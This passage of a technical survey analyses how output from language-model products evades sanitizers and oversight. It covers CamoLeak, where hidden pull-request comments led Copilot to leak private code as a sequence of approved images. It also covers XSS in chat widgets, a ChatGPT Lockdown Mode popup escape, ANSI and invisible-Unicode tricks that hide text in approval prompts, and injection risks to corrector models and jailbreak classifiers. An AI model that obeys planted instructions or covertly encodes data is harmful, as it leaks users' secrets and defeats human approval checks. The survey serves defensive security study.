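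Four years later GitHub extended the proxy to images that already used encryption. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* (2014) gives speed as one reason and privacy as the other, since outside sites would no longer receive details of the visitor's browser. GitLab, a competitor, supports the same kind of proxy to stop people from collecting readers' IP addresses by posting an image.

The documentation in GitHub's *camo* and in *go-camo*, a compatible program, describes how the rewriting works:

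1. The website finds the address of an outside image, u, in a user's text.
2. It computes a signature from u and a secret key K, which it shares with the proxy.
3. It replaces u with an address on the proxy's domain that contains the signature and an encoded copy of u.
4. The visitor's browser requests this new address.
5. The proxy computes the signature again. If the two signatures match, it fetches the image from u and passes it on.

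The new address therefore has this form:

**proxy's domain / HMAC(K, u) / encoded u**

HMAC is a standard signing function. Anyone with the key can compute the signature quickly, but forging one without the key is impractical, and changing a single character of u invalidates the old signature. GitHub's documentation says the signature lets the company ban addresses, limit the number of requests and clear stored copies, but doesn't mention data leaks.

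Camo also restricts the types of content it delivers, but its first rules were too loose. *camo content type xss* (GitHub, 2014) reports that the proxy checked only whether a response's declared type began with "image", so a response could name a web page type after that word. *camo xss* (GitHub, 2014) reports that Camo also forwarded responses that declared no type, and Firefox and Internet Explorer guessed one. Either flaw could have let a supposed image load as a web page with a script. GitHub responded to the first with a strict list of types and moved the proxy to a domain separate from github.com, where such a script could do less damage.

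### What the signature guarantees

Camo became part of GitHub's defence against leaks a few years later. *GitHub's CSP journey* (GitHub, 2016) explains why the site's CSP restricts images as well as scripts. An attacker who can insert markup into a page may add an image tag whose address has an opening quotation mark but no closing one. The browser then treats the markup that follows, up to the next quotation mark, as part of the address. If that markup contains a secret token, the browser sends the token to the attacker's server.

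GitHub hired Cure53 to look for leaks that the policy still allowed, and *GitHub's post-CSP journey* by GitHub (2017) describes the results. Two outside services on the list of permitted image sources could carry data to an attacker. Google Analytics would record text from an image address in whichever customer's account the address named, and Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, could relay data. GitHub removed both from the list and began fetching Gravatar pictures through Camo.

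The company reasoned that Camo was safe because an attacker would need to know an image's whole address in advance to get a valid signature for it. In the attacks that Cure53 had examined, the address included a secret the attacker did not yet know. This argument is correct only for leaks that put the secret in the address.

A valid signature proves that GitHub's server has processed this exact address and that nobody has altered it since. It gives little information about the image's host, because GitHub lets its users post images from across the web. It also doesn't restrict who may use the address. GitHub warns in its help pages that anyone who has a Camo address can view the image behind it.

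A proxy does not hide everything from the host. Fastmail's *Better security and privacy through image proxying* points out that a sender can still identify a reader if the image's address contains tracking data. The host also learns when someone requests a particular image, unless the proxy has already stored a copy. For an image in an ordinary project description, this reveals little more than that the page has visitors.

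### Hidden comments in a pull request

Mayraz hid the instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment in the description of a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code). GitHub officially supports these comments for text that readers shouldn't see. The project's owner received the usual notification, but it didn't show the comment. Copilot still read the comment when asked to explain the pull request, and the attack worked on any user who visited the page, not only the owner.

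Copilot works with its user's permissions, so it could also read the user's private projects. In Mayraz's first version of the attack, Copilot put private code into the address of a link, and the code leaked when the user clicked. An image would have leaked the code without a click, but GitHub's CSP blocked images from outside domains. The CSP allowed Camo's domain, but the model had no key to sign an address containing the stolen code, and Copilot Chat did not sign addresses for it.

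The final version used only addresses that already had valid signatures. With it, Mayraz obtained the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's whole codebase for a cloud access key and leaked what it found. Legit Security gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, slightly above Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak. Legit Security published recordings of successful attacks but no success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliably Copilot followed the instructions.

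Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. GitHub fixed it by August 14, 2025. The first news reports listed in the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) date from October 8. The OECD classes the case as an incident and counts the leak of private code as harm to property and a violation of users' rights. The leaks that Legit Security describes were demonstrations, not attacks on real victims.

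Some accounts, including a blog post by the software vendor MintMCP, call CamoLeak CVE-2025-59145. But according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail*, that number belongs to malware that was in a package of colour names and tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Legit Security's report doesn't give a CVE number for CamoLeak.

### A message made of approved images

Suppose a prison allows an inmate to send four kinds of picture postcard, with nothing written on them, and a censor inspects every card. If the inmate and a friend have agreed on a code, three cards in a row can convey any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 messages. The censor finds nothing on the cards because the message is in the choice of cards and their order. With k kinds of card and n cards in a row,

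**number of possible messages = kⁿ**

In CamoLeak, the model read the private text and encoded it in its answer as a sequence of approved images, using a code in the hidden instructions. The browser requested the images, Camo verified each signature and fetched the image, and the order of requests reaching Mayraz's server spelled out the text. With 36 images, one for each letter and digit, a 20-character password would take 20 requests.

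GitHub had reasoned in 2017 that an attacker could not know the full address, but Mayraz knew every address in full and needed only their order. The attacks GitHub had considered relied on plain markup, which can capture the text that follows it but can't read that text and translate it into a code, as Copilot could.

No parser differential was involved. Camo and the browser agreed about every address, and the safety condition held as long as "forbidden" meant an image without GitHub's approval. If A(u) is the test of a single address, the whole answer passes when

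**A(u₁) and A(u₂) and … and A(uₙ)**

are all true. The result is the same if someone shuffles the addresses, while the message changes completely. A stricter test can reduce the number of approved images, but it can't detect information in their order. Even with a single approved image, the model can still convey one yes-or-no answer by including it or leaving it out, a limit that matters more when the model itself is the adversary.

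OpenAI checks that an address is already on the public web, but like Camo's signature, this shows only that the address existed before the model used it. OpenAI therefore promises to prevent quiet leaks only "through the URL itself". In 2023, two years before CamoLeak, Embrace The Red described leaks through a series of fixed addresses. It has since noted that OpenAI's paper on the protection acknowledges them.

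In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied a related weakness in agents that open web pages and call other software. A malicious page made their test agent, which used a small Qwen model, send out private data with a probability of about 0.89 over 480 runs, even when its final answer looked harmless. Splitting the data over several requests could get it past defences that inspected each request separately, but made the attack less reliable. A filter could in principle have reassembled the pieces because they contained the data itself, whereas in CamoLeak it would have had to know the code used to represent the data.

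### Why GitHub removed images from the chat

Copilot Chat stopped displaying any images, which Legit Security describes as the fix. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz it had disallowed the use of Camo to leak users' data. MintMCP lists these as two measures, but they may be the same change, since a chat without images makes no requests to Camo.

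GitHub had tried a narrower fix for an earlier leak in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes that June 2024 fix, which blocked Markdown images from untrusted domains. It would not have helped against CamoLeak, because every image in that attack came from a domain GitHub trusted as its own.

GitHub has not explained publicly why it went further this time, but the rewriting had no bug to fix. Every signature was genuine, so GitHub would have had to change what a signature allowed. It could, for example, have tied each signature to the page it was made for, so that an image approved for a comment would not load in a chat. Camo would then have needed a reliable way to identify the page behind each request, and GitHub would have had to replace the addresses already in use across the site.

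The case study of EchoLeak recommended a proxy that accepts only signed, unexpired addresses. Camo's addresses were signed but did not expire. An expiry date would have been easier to add, but on its own it would only have made the attack less convenient, because a series of images can carry a message for as long as the addresses remain valid.

Embrace The Red suggests limiting repetition, either by storing each response for a few minutes or by refusing to fetch the same address twice in a session. Both measures reduce how much can leak, but an agent that can use each of 36 addresses only once can still request them in 36! different orders. The choice of order can carry about 138 bits, or as much information as 26 random letters and digits, which is enough for many passwords. Embrace The Red adds that an attacker with a larger website could use thousands of addresses. Browsers also store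 images and may send requests out of order, which makes a message harder to read. Mayraz's attack accounted for stored copies and still worked.

GitHub could fix this more thoroughly by downloading each image once, when a user posts it, and never contacting the outside host again. What Copilot displayed later would then reveal nothing to the host. But GitHub would have to store all those images, and images that change would go out of date. GitHub's help pages include instructions for people whose updated images don't appear, so some users depend on fresh copies.

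All of these changes would have affected a proxy that serves the whole site, just to keep a feature that the chat could do without. Copilot Chat's answers are mainly explanations and code, which it can still display. Users can no longer see a diagram or screenshot in the answer and have to open the file that contains it. MintMCP fairly calls the fix "blunt" for removing a useful feature, but GitHub could apply it quickly and didn't have to predict every encoding an attacker might invent.

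Turning off images closed only the route that needed no click. Hidden comments could still reach Copilot, and two of Mayraz's demonstrations did not use images. In one, private code leaked through a link the user clicked. In the other, Copilot recommended a malicious software package to a user who had only asked for an explanation of the pull request.

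## Chat widgets, previews and terminals: text interpreted again after sanitizing

GitHub fixed CamoLeak in one place, its chat window, but in many products other programs process a model's text after it has been sanitized. An add-on may draw a diagram from it, help desk software may show it to an employee, or a developer's terminal may print it. A sanitizer protects only the program its developers had in mind, and another program may interpret the same text as an instruction.

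### The same flaw in two customer chats

Escape, a company that sells AI-driven security tests, found the same XSS flaw at two unrelated companies within weeks. Both used react-markdown, a component that turns Markdown into page elements, in their customer chats. By default, react-markdown displays raw HTML as plain text. Both companies turned off this protection by adding rehype-raw, a plugin that turns raw HTML into page elements, and neither had a sanitizer after it.

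React-markdown still ran one check, which accepts only harmless types of address, such as web and email addresses, in links, images and frames. The check finds addresses using a list of the HTML attributes that hold them. The `srcdoc` attribute of an `iframe` isn't on this list because it holds a complete HTML document, so the check skipped it and the browser parsed the document.

Browsers don't run a script tag that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, which is why most filters don't guard against it, according to Escape. But the browser parses an embedded document from scratch and runs its scripts. Unless the developer restricts the frame, those scripts have the same access as the surrounding page. The address check worked for values that a browser would fetch, but this value went to an HTML parser.

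According to Escape, a customer who plants a script in their own chat can endanger other people who read the conversation. The customer might share a link to it or ask for help from support staff, who often have more access than the customer.

Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* shows how far this can go. The security company attacked a customer's live system in an authorized exercise, then rebuilt it as a fictional medical assistant to protect the customer's identity. The attack combined several weaknesses:

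1. The researchers asked the model to end its answer with a frame containing a script, and the page ran the script.
2. Every conversation had a predictable address, and the server didn't check whether the person opening it was its owner. The researchers could therefore send the conversation to someone else.
3. The script ran in that person's browser and read the cookie that kept them logged in, because the site had not made the cookie off limits to scripts.
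4. With the cookie, the researchers could log in as that person.

One click by an administrator let an attacker take over the whole platform. Quarkslab considers the first weakness the most important to fix and recommends validating and encoding every answer from the model. It also recommends a strict CSP and a check on who may open a conversation.

In Quarkslab's attack, the script was in the frame's address, where react-markdown's check would have caught it. A developer who tested Escape's two chats with only that attack could have concluded the chats were safe. Neither security company names its customers or reports whether they made the recommended fixes.

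An attacker may not need to use the chat. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a flaw in a bank's AI assistant. The researcher first had to paste a malicious prompt into the chat, then looked for ways to deliver it to a customer. One was an invoice that the customer might ask the assistant to process. Another was the reference line of a bank transfer, which anyone sending the customer money can fill in and which the assistant reads when the customer asks about recent transactions.

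Escape gives a similar example from NoteGen, a note-taking program (CVE-2026-17496). A malicious reference file contained instructions for the model to write HTML, and the program inserted the answer into its own window without sanitizing it. A script in that HTML then ran with the privileges of a desktop program, which are often greater than those of a web page.

### Diagrams and highlighted code

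Chat answers often contain code, formulas and diagrams, which applications usually hand to specialized tools. A syntax highlighter puts tags around keywords to colour them, KaTeX typesets formulas, and Mermaid draws diagrams from short text descriptions. Because each of these tools writes new HTML or SVG, Escape advises developers to treat every such extension as a second HTML generator.

If the sanitizer runs before the extension, it sees only the description of the diagram, which may not contain a single tag. Let G be the extension and y the sanitizer's output. The browser receives G(y), so the safety condition becomes:

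**C(G(y)) contains nothing forbidden.**

A sanitizer that makes C(y) safe doesn't guarantee this. The failure resembles desanitization, where an application edits markup after cleaning it, but here the dangerous markup doesn't exist until the extension writes it.

OneUptime, a program for monitoring websites, had this problem (CVE-2026-32308). According to Escape, its Markdown viewer ran Mermaid with a loose security setting and inserted the finished diagram through `innerHTML`. Mermaid lets a diagram's author specify what happens when someone clicks part of it, and attackers could use this to run code. The flaw affected every field that displayed Markdown, from internal incident notes to public status page announcements.

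Code blocks can be unsafe even when the highlighter escapes its text correctly. A 2024 advisory from the security company KoreLogic describes a chat page that safely displayed an image tag inside an ordinary code block. The attack instead used code-block markers that were uneven and not properly closed. When escaping depends on where a code block begins and ends, it can fail if the program that finds those boundaries gets them wrong.

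Escape explains why the sanitizer often doesn't run last, even though that seems an obvious solution. A sanitizer with ordinary settings strips the highlighter's colours and Mermaid's drawings, so someone moves it earlier until the feature works again. It can end up before rehype-raw, where raw HTML is still unparsed text and the sanitizer finds nothing to remove. A reviewer will still see a sanitizer in the code, and neither company's existing checks had caught the flaw.

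Most teams can remove rehype-raw, since tables, links and code blocks work without it. If an application needs raw HTML, Escape recommends sanitizing the tree after rehype-raw with a list of permitted tags and attributes. A list of forbidden attributes fails if its author forgets one, as in a filter that covered ordinary frame addresses but missed `srcdoc`. The sanitizer can still run last without removing syntax colours if the developer permits the specific tags and attributes that the highlighter adds. This takes longer than moving the sanitizer ahead of the highlighter, and the developer has to review the list when the highlighter changes.

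Each place that displays the text needs this treatment. The company may have secured its chat widget but still show the same conversation in a support console, a ticket or an email. Escape observes that these places often use different filters and that usually no single team is responsible for all of them. Escape sells tests for this problem, so it has an interest in making it sound widespread, and two cases are little evidence of how common it is. But developers can easily check for the cause Escape describes by looking at whether their application uses rehype-raw and what comes after it.

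### What Lockdown Mode promised

ChatGPT can turn a block of HTML code into a small working web page, called a preview. A sanitizer that removed scripts would stop the page from running as the user wants, so OpenAI instead puts the preview in a sandboxed frame, which the browser keeps separate from the rest of ChatGPT. The frame can't read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data, and it normally needs the user's consent to contact other websites.

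OpenAI introduced a stricter ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data in February 2026, first for organizations and from June 4 for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that the setting would "deterministically" disable features that an attacker could use to steal data through prompt injection. For example, ChatGPT would browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing would send no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

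OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists further restrictions. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and users can't grant network access to code that ChatGPT has written in Canvas, its editing workspace. The mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, in which private data leaves the conversation. It does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI adds that it can't guarantee that the mode will keep data from leaving, partly because of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

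### A popup that escaped the preview

Researchers at the security company Check Point bypassed these restrictions using popup windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes their explanation. ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the frame's sandbox settings still allowed popups and let them leave the sandbox.

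The interception covered only the original preview's function for opening windows. Browsers give each frame its own set of functions, so the researchers created a new frame inside the preview and used its unmodified popup function. The window it opened was free of the sandbox's restrictions and could send chat data to an attacker. It could also display anything the attacker chose, such as a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware.

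An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a customized version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. Browsers usually block a popup unless the user has just clicked something, but in ChatGPT's desktop program the attack worked without a click. Check Point concluded more broadly that "AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment", a quote TechRadar used as the headline of its article.

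OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, and the researchers published it in early November. According to TechRadar, OpenAI made the change on its own servers. The mistake was to enforce a rule in the preview's own scripts while the browser's settings allowed what the rule was meant to prevent. If OpenAI had removed the frame's permission to open popups, the browser would have blocked them in that frame and every frame nested inside it.

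Lockdown Mode was deterministic in the same sense as Copilot's link filter in EchoLeak. It reliably disabled the features on its list, but data could still leak through the popup.

### A graph that listened to the preview

A second flaw in ChatGPT's previews let an attacker take over another person's account. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at Parameter, a security company, did this with a preview and an ordinary graph in the same conversation. As intended, the preview could not read the page around it. However, browsers let frames send each other messages, and the receiving page has to check who sent them.

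To display the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library for mathematical formulas that includes an on-screen keyboard. MathLive listened in the main ChatGPT page for messages about this keyboard and accepted them from any sender. A message could change the keyboard's layout, which could contain HTML. When MathLive showed the keyboard, it inserted that HTML into the main page through `innerHTML`.

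MathLive first passed the HTML through a function whose name suggested it might clean the HTML, but which only marked it as trusted and returned it unchanged. The researchers could therefore insert a new frame into the main page, this time without a sandbox. As in Escape's two cases, the frame contained an embedded document with the same access as the page around it.

ChatGPT's CSP then blocked the attacker's own scripts, but it allowed scripts from YouTube. One of YouTube's services copied part of a request into its reply, which a browser would run as a script, so the attacker got code past the CSP by putting it in a request to that service. EchoLeak also used a service on an approved domain, but to send private data out.

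In the first working attack, the messages came from a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled and that a victim would have had to connect or use beforehand. The researchers then tried attaching the preview as a file, but the graph disappeared when they shared the conversation, so nothing was left to receive the messages. They succeeded when they had ChatGPT write both the graph and the preview in one ordinary conversation and then shared its public link. At first, the victim had to open the link and click "Preview" once. The researchers later made the preview open automatically, which worked three times in a separate account. They confirmed that the script could list a victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server.

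OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26, 2026, and paid a reward of $5,000. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called that "a bit cheap" for such a serious vulnerability. Check Point told The Hacker News that this flaw and its own were different faults in the same component. Goyal's account suggests that MathLive should accept messages only from approved senders and clean any HTML they contain. A sanitizer for ChatGPT's answers would not have helped, because the HTML reached the main page in a message from a preview that was supposed to run scripts.

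### Control codes in a terminal

Many programming assistants run in a terminal, a text window in which developers type commands. A terminal displays HTML as plain text, so a script tag in an answer doesn't run, but it does interpret control codes, sequences of characters that change the colour of text, move the cursor or clear the screen. Most of these codes begin with an invisible character called escape.

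The same answer can therefore be harmless in one place and dangerous in another:

| Part of the answer | In a web page | In a terminal | To a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An HTML tag | May become an element | Visible text | Readable text |
| A control code | Stray characters | An instruction to the terminal | Readable text |
| An invisible Unicode character | Usually nothing visible | Usually nothing visible | Often readable text |

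Some control codes do more than change the display. jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025), a programmer's blog post, mentions one that copies text to the user's clipboard, even from a remote computer. Control codes are also not completely standardized, according to the post, so a developer who writes a filter can't assume that every terminal will interpret a code the same way. According to MITRE, attackers can use control codes to display fake prompts and, in some terminals, to run their own code.

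Leon Derczynski showed in 2024 that language models can write control codes. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* then tested what an attacker could do with this, using a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the answer. When the user asked for a summary of a malicious page, the model's answer changed the terminal's colours, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep.

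Other tests hid text in the answer or wrote a command to the user's clipboard. Most terminals removed the final line break when the user pasted the command, but some kept it, so the command ran immediately. A clickable link could carry private data in its address, although VS Code's terminal asked for confirmation before opening it. Apple's Terminal had a known flaw that let control codes make it look up an internet address, which could leak data without a click. These tests used a demonstration program that printed the model's output unfiltered, so they show what terminals allow but not how many real products were at risk.

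*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant for the terminal. The test used tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software, and found that Claude Code did not filter control codes from the tools' descriptions or output.

In one test, a tool returned a few lines about the user's computers, including an instruction that Windows machines had to download software from the attacker's server. Control codes made this line white on a white background, so the user didn't see it. The model still received the line, and it recommended the server when the user asked for help. An attacker could also use other codes to move the cursor back and write harmless text over an instruction, or to clear the screen after the instruction was displayed.

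In this attack, the terminal and the model interpreted the same text differently. A filter that checked only for dangerous effects on the terminal might let white text through, since colour is harmless by itself. Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder before printing a tool's output. This stops codes that begin with the escape character, but not the backspace character, which Embrace The Red also used to remove text from the screen.

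Embrace The Red proposes a broader remedy that converts control characters to a visible notation by default and lets a program turn them back on if it needs them. It also suggests allowing only a chosen set of characters. Visible notation avoids a problem with deletion, which can create the sequence it was meant to remove, as in the toy "cat" filter.

### Approving a command that is partly hidden

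Control codes are especially dangerous in approval prompts. Programming assistants can run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission first. The user's decision is then the last check, and it depends on the prompt showing the whole command. Let V(y) be what the user sees and E(y) what the computer will do. The prompt protects the user only if:

**V(y) shows everything in E(y).**

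The AI agent OpenClaw broke this rule in early 2026. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection*, a tool's title could carry control codes into the approval prompt and the permission log, so an untrusted tool could change what the user saw when deciding whether to approve it. Version 2026.3.25 fixed this by cleaning titles where they enter the program and removing more kinds of control codes.

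OpenClaw could clean the titles once, at the source, because a title is plain text wherever it appears. This wouldn't work as well for a model's whole answer, which may legitimately contain HTML examples. A programmer might read those examples in a terminal, but a web page would need to handle them differently.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, creates a similar problem without control codes, because some of its characters are invisible. These include zero-width spaces, marks that set the direction of writing, and a group called tags that duplicates the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. People can't see tag characters, but software still receives their numbers, and a model may read a series of tags as words. Embrace The Red had earlier shown that tag characters allow hidden communication in web applications, a technique it calls ASCII smuggling. Google's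 Gemini could not reliably write these characters by itself, but it could when it ran a program to produce them.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in its approval dialog. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology company's developer blog, reports that tabs or invisible Unicode characters could hide part of a command from the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.223, which also included a separate fix for a related flaw that allowed part of a specially written command to be hidden from Claude Code's automatic permission checks.

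Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them to control how letters join, and many emoji depend on them, including the flags of Scotland and Wales. Commands rarely need them, so an approval dialog can show each one as a visible code, or refuse the command, with little inconvenience to the user.

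## Language models that correct another model's answer

Rules about tags, addresses and control codes cannot detect a false statement or a dangerous recipe written in ordinary words, so some developers have a corrector model rewrite the upstream model's answer.

### Aligner, a small model that rewrites every answer

In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues at Peking University described a corrector that can work with any upstream model. They wanted an alternative to retraining a large model whenever its behaviour needed improving. The corrector needs only the question and the answer, so it also works with models available only as an online service.

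The team trained it as follows:

1. They collected 27,000 questions and generated answers to them with several open models.
2. GPT-4, a large Llama 2 model and human annotators revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They kept any answer that already met the principles.
3. Aligner first trained on examples in which the "correction" was a copy of the original answer, so that it learned to leave text alone.
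4. It then trained on the real corrections.

Let q be the question, x the original answer and y the revised one. Training reduces the average of

**−log M(y | q, x)**

where M(y | q, x) is the probability that the corrector assigns to the revised answer. The value is small when that probability is high.

Aligner writes out the whole answer again even if it changes nothing. It has learned to copy good text, and no separate code passes that text through unchanged. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner edits more or less depending on the quality of the original, and that its early layers largely determine how much it edits. By strengthening or weakening one pattern in the model's internal activity, they could shift it from copying to heavy rewriting.

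They built three versions, with about 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and tested them on answers from 11 models. According to the paper's abstract, the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. But the helpfulness figure comes from two tests of ordinary dialogue. The 21.9% gain in helpfulness on the two sets of safety questions is a better guide for anyone who wants a safety filter.

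Aligner also made some answers worse. On one set of safety questions, the middle version reduced helpfulness for three of the 11 models, by as much as 6.6% for the largest Llama 2. All three versions made GPT-4 slightly less reliable on a test of common misconceptions, by 0.2% to 1.2%. The GPT-4 losses are small, but they contradict the paper's statement that the middle version markedly improved GPT-4 on every dimension tested. GPT-4's answers also gained more helpfulness when it criticized and revised them itself (26.6%) than when Aligner corrected them (17.5%), although Aligner improved harmlessness more.

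The models in these tests, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, and Aligner is mainly useful as a clear, published example of the design. A follow-up, *Stream Aligner* (2025), works through an answer one sentence at a time, copying or rewriting each one. This would suit streaming better, because the application would only have to hold back the current sentence.

### Microsoft's correction feature

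In September 2024 Microsoft announced a preview of a feature called "correction" in Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service for developers. It deals with hallucinations, in this case statements that the application's source documents don't support. Microsoft already had a detector for these, and customers had asked what they could do with a flagged answer besides block it. The feature works in five steps:

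1. The application sends the service an answer and the source documents.
2. The detector marks any sentence that the documents don't support.
3. This triggers a request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the documents.
4. If the sentence has nothing to do with the documents, the model may remove it. Otherwise the model rewrites it to match them.
5. The service returns the corrected text, and the user never sees the original.

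Microsoft's documentation for the feature, *Groundedness detection*, gives the example of a medical summary that calls a patient Kevin when the name in the source document is Jane. The service changes the name to Jane, but it relies only on the source document, so Microsoft tells developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company said correction makes output more reliable but does not guarantee perfect results.

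In May 2026 the documentation still labelled correction a preview and said that the detector supported only English.

### How often rewriting fixes the error

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a similar system that Microsoft used in its products, but does not identify it as the Azure feature. Three small models look for unsupported names, sentences and phrases, and a fourth combines their scores. GPT-4 then rewrites what they flag.

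The team tested the system on summaries containing 630 separate points, and it flagged 25. A human reviewer found that 15 of the 25 were real errors and that rewriting had fixed ten of those. The remaining ten flags were false alarms, and the published figures don't show whether rewriting damaged any of these correct points.

In a month of real use, rewriting reduced the share of blocked answers from 3.2% to 0.58%, so most of the users who would have received nothing got an answer. Because only flagged answers went to GPT-4, the typical delay stayed at about 1.2 seconds. For the slowest 2% of requests, rewriting added about 4.7 seconds to a 2.4-second delay.

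The team accepted weaker corrections in return for speed. In an earlier test, GPT-4 fixed 66% of the errors when instructed to analyse the whole answer, but it wrote 587 tokens on average. With shorter instructions that limited rewriting to the faulty sentences, it fixed 44.7% and needed 130 tokens.

GPT-4 also judged the corrections in that test and in the monitoring of real use. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to rate their own output as correct. This was one reason they built the detector from other kinds of model. The human review is therefore better evidence, although 15 errors are too few to give a precise rate.

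### Instructions addressed to the corrector

An HTML sanitizer may misread a tag, but it never obeys a sentence. A corrector model might, since it is open to prompt injection like the upstream model. If d stands for the source documents, its output is

**y = M(q, x, d)**

and an attacker who controls part of any of the three inputs has some influence over y.

How an attacker's text reaches the corrector depends on the design. Aligner receives only the question and the answer, so an outsider's text has to appear in the upstream model's answer first. Microsoft's feature also sends the source documents to the correcting model, so text planted in a document can reach that model even if the upstream model ignored it. However, the feature calls the correcting model only when the detector flags something, whereas Aligner processes every answer.

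Dividing the work between two components doesn't remove the problem. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023), a detector explains what is wrong with each sentence and a second model rewrites it. The rewriter "strictly trusts and follows the instructions" of the detector so that it can focus on producing fluent text. If an attacker's text misled the detector, the rewriter would follow the mistaken instructions.

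A corrector can also fail by refusing to correct an answer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a related defence, in which a model paraphrases untrusted text before the main model reads it. If the text is harmful, the paraphrasing model may refuse instead of paraphrasing it. In a corrector, the user would receive such a refusal in place of the answer. That is safer than passing on something harmful, but it would also let an attacker suppress a good answer.

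The possible outputs of a corrector are much harder to determine than those of an ordinary sanitizer. The BEK system could check whether an escaping function can produce a given attack string. A language model can produce almost any string, so it is more useful to estimate how likely a harmful one is, which depends on the input the attacker chooses.

### Planted content that needs no instruction

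A corrector that treats documents as the standard of truth can also replace a correct answer with a false one when a document is wrong, even if the model never follows a planted instruction. In Microsoft's example, suppose the patient really is called Kevin but someone has put "Jane" in the source document. The upstream model answers "Kevin", perhaps because the name appeared earlier in the conversation. The detector flags the name because it doesn't match the document, and the corrector changes it to "Jane". The user receives a false answer that has passed an accuracy check, even though every component worked as designed.

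This is a creation failure, like that of the HTML sanitizers that turned harmless text into a live image tag. Maintainers could fix the bugs in those sanitizers, but a corrector that copies from its sources is working as its developers intended, and an update can't enable it to identify which document is trustworthy.

The risk depends on who can add to the documents. A hospital's own records or a bank's published interest rates are fairly safe. An assistant that searches a mailbox may retrieve a stranger's email, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. If the application used everything it retrieved as source material, that stranger could overrule the upstream model. The developer can prevent this by choosing the documents for correction separately from those for answering, and more strictly. But those documents would then support less of the answer, so the detector will flag more correct sentences.

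### Measurements of injection

Searches of the research literature found no measurement of prompt injection against Aligner or Microsoft's correction feature. The tests above used ordinary mistakes and harmful questions, not text written to manipulate the corrector, so their success rates don't apply to such attacks.

The closest results come from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which tested models on tasks including grammar correction and summarization. In each test, the model's input text also contained an instruction to do something else. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well the model performed this injected task.

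In four of the paper's sets of results, the average score over seven injected tasks was about 0.3 to 0.6 when the model was supposed to correct grammar, and about 0.2 to 0.7 when it was supposed to summarize. The conditions included defences such as paraphrasing the text first or breaking its words into smaller pieces. Individual scores ranged from 0 to more than 0.9, so the outcome depended heavily on the injected task.

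Giving a model a narrow editing job clearly did not protect it in 2023, but these numbers can't be used as estimates for a corrector today. The models were older, and the attacker's text went straight into the material they were editing. A corrector that sees only the upstream model's answer receives whatever is left of the attacker's text after that model has summarized, reworded or ignored it, so attacks might succeed less often. This doesn't apply to a corrector that reads the documents directly.

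### Classifiers that can only block

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also use language models to check answers, but they don't rewrite them. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to reveal information it would normally withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

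One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

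In an earlier test with a stricter prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. As a result, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. As in SearchLeak, the check was correct but the application acted on it too late.

A more basic limitation was that the answer classifier did not receive the prompt. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the prompt that explains their wording. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they split the work into two stages. The first uses little compute to check everything and passes suspicious cases to a better classifier.

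In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing. It costs almost nothing to run and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those cases, the system combines the two results:

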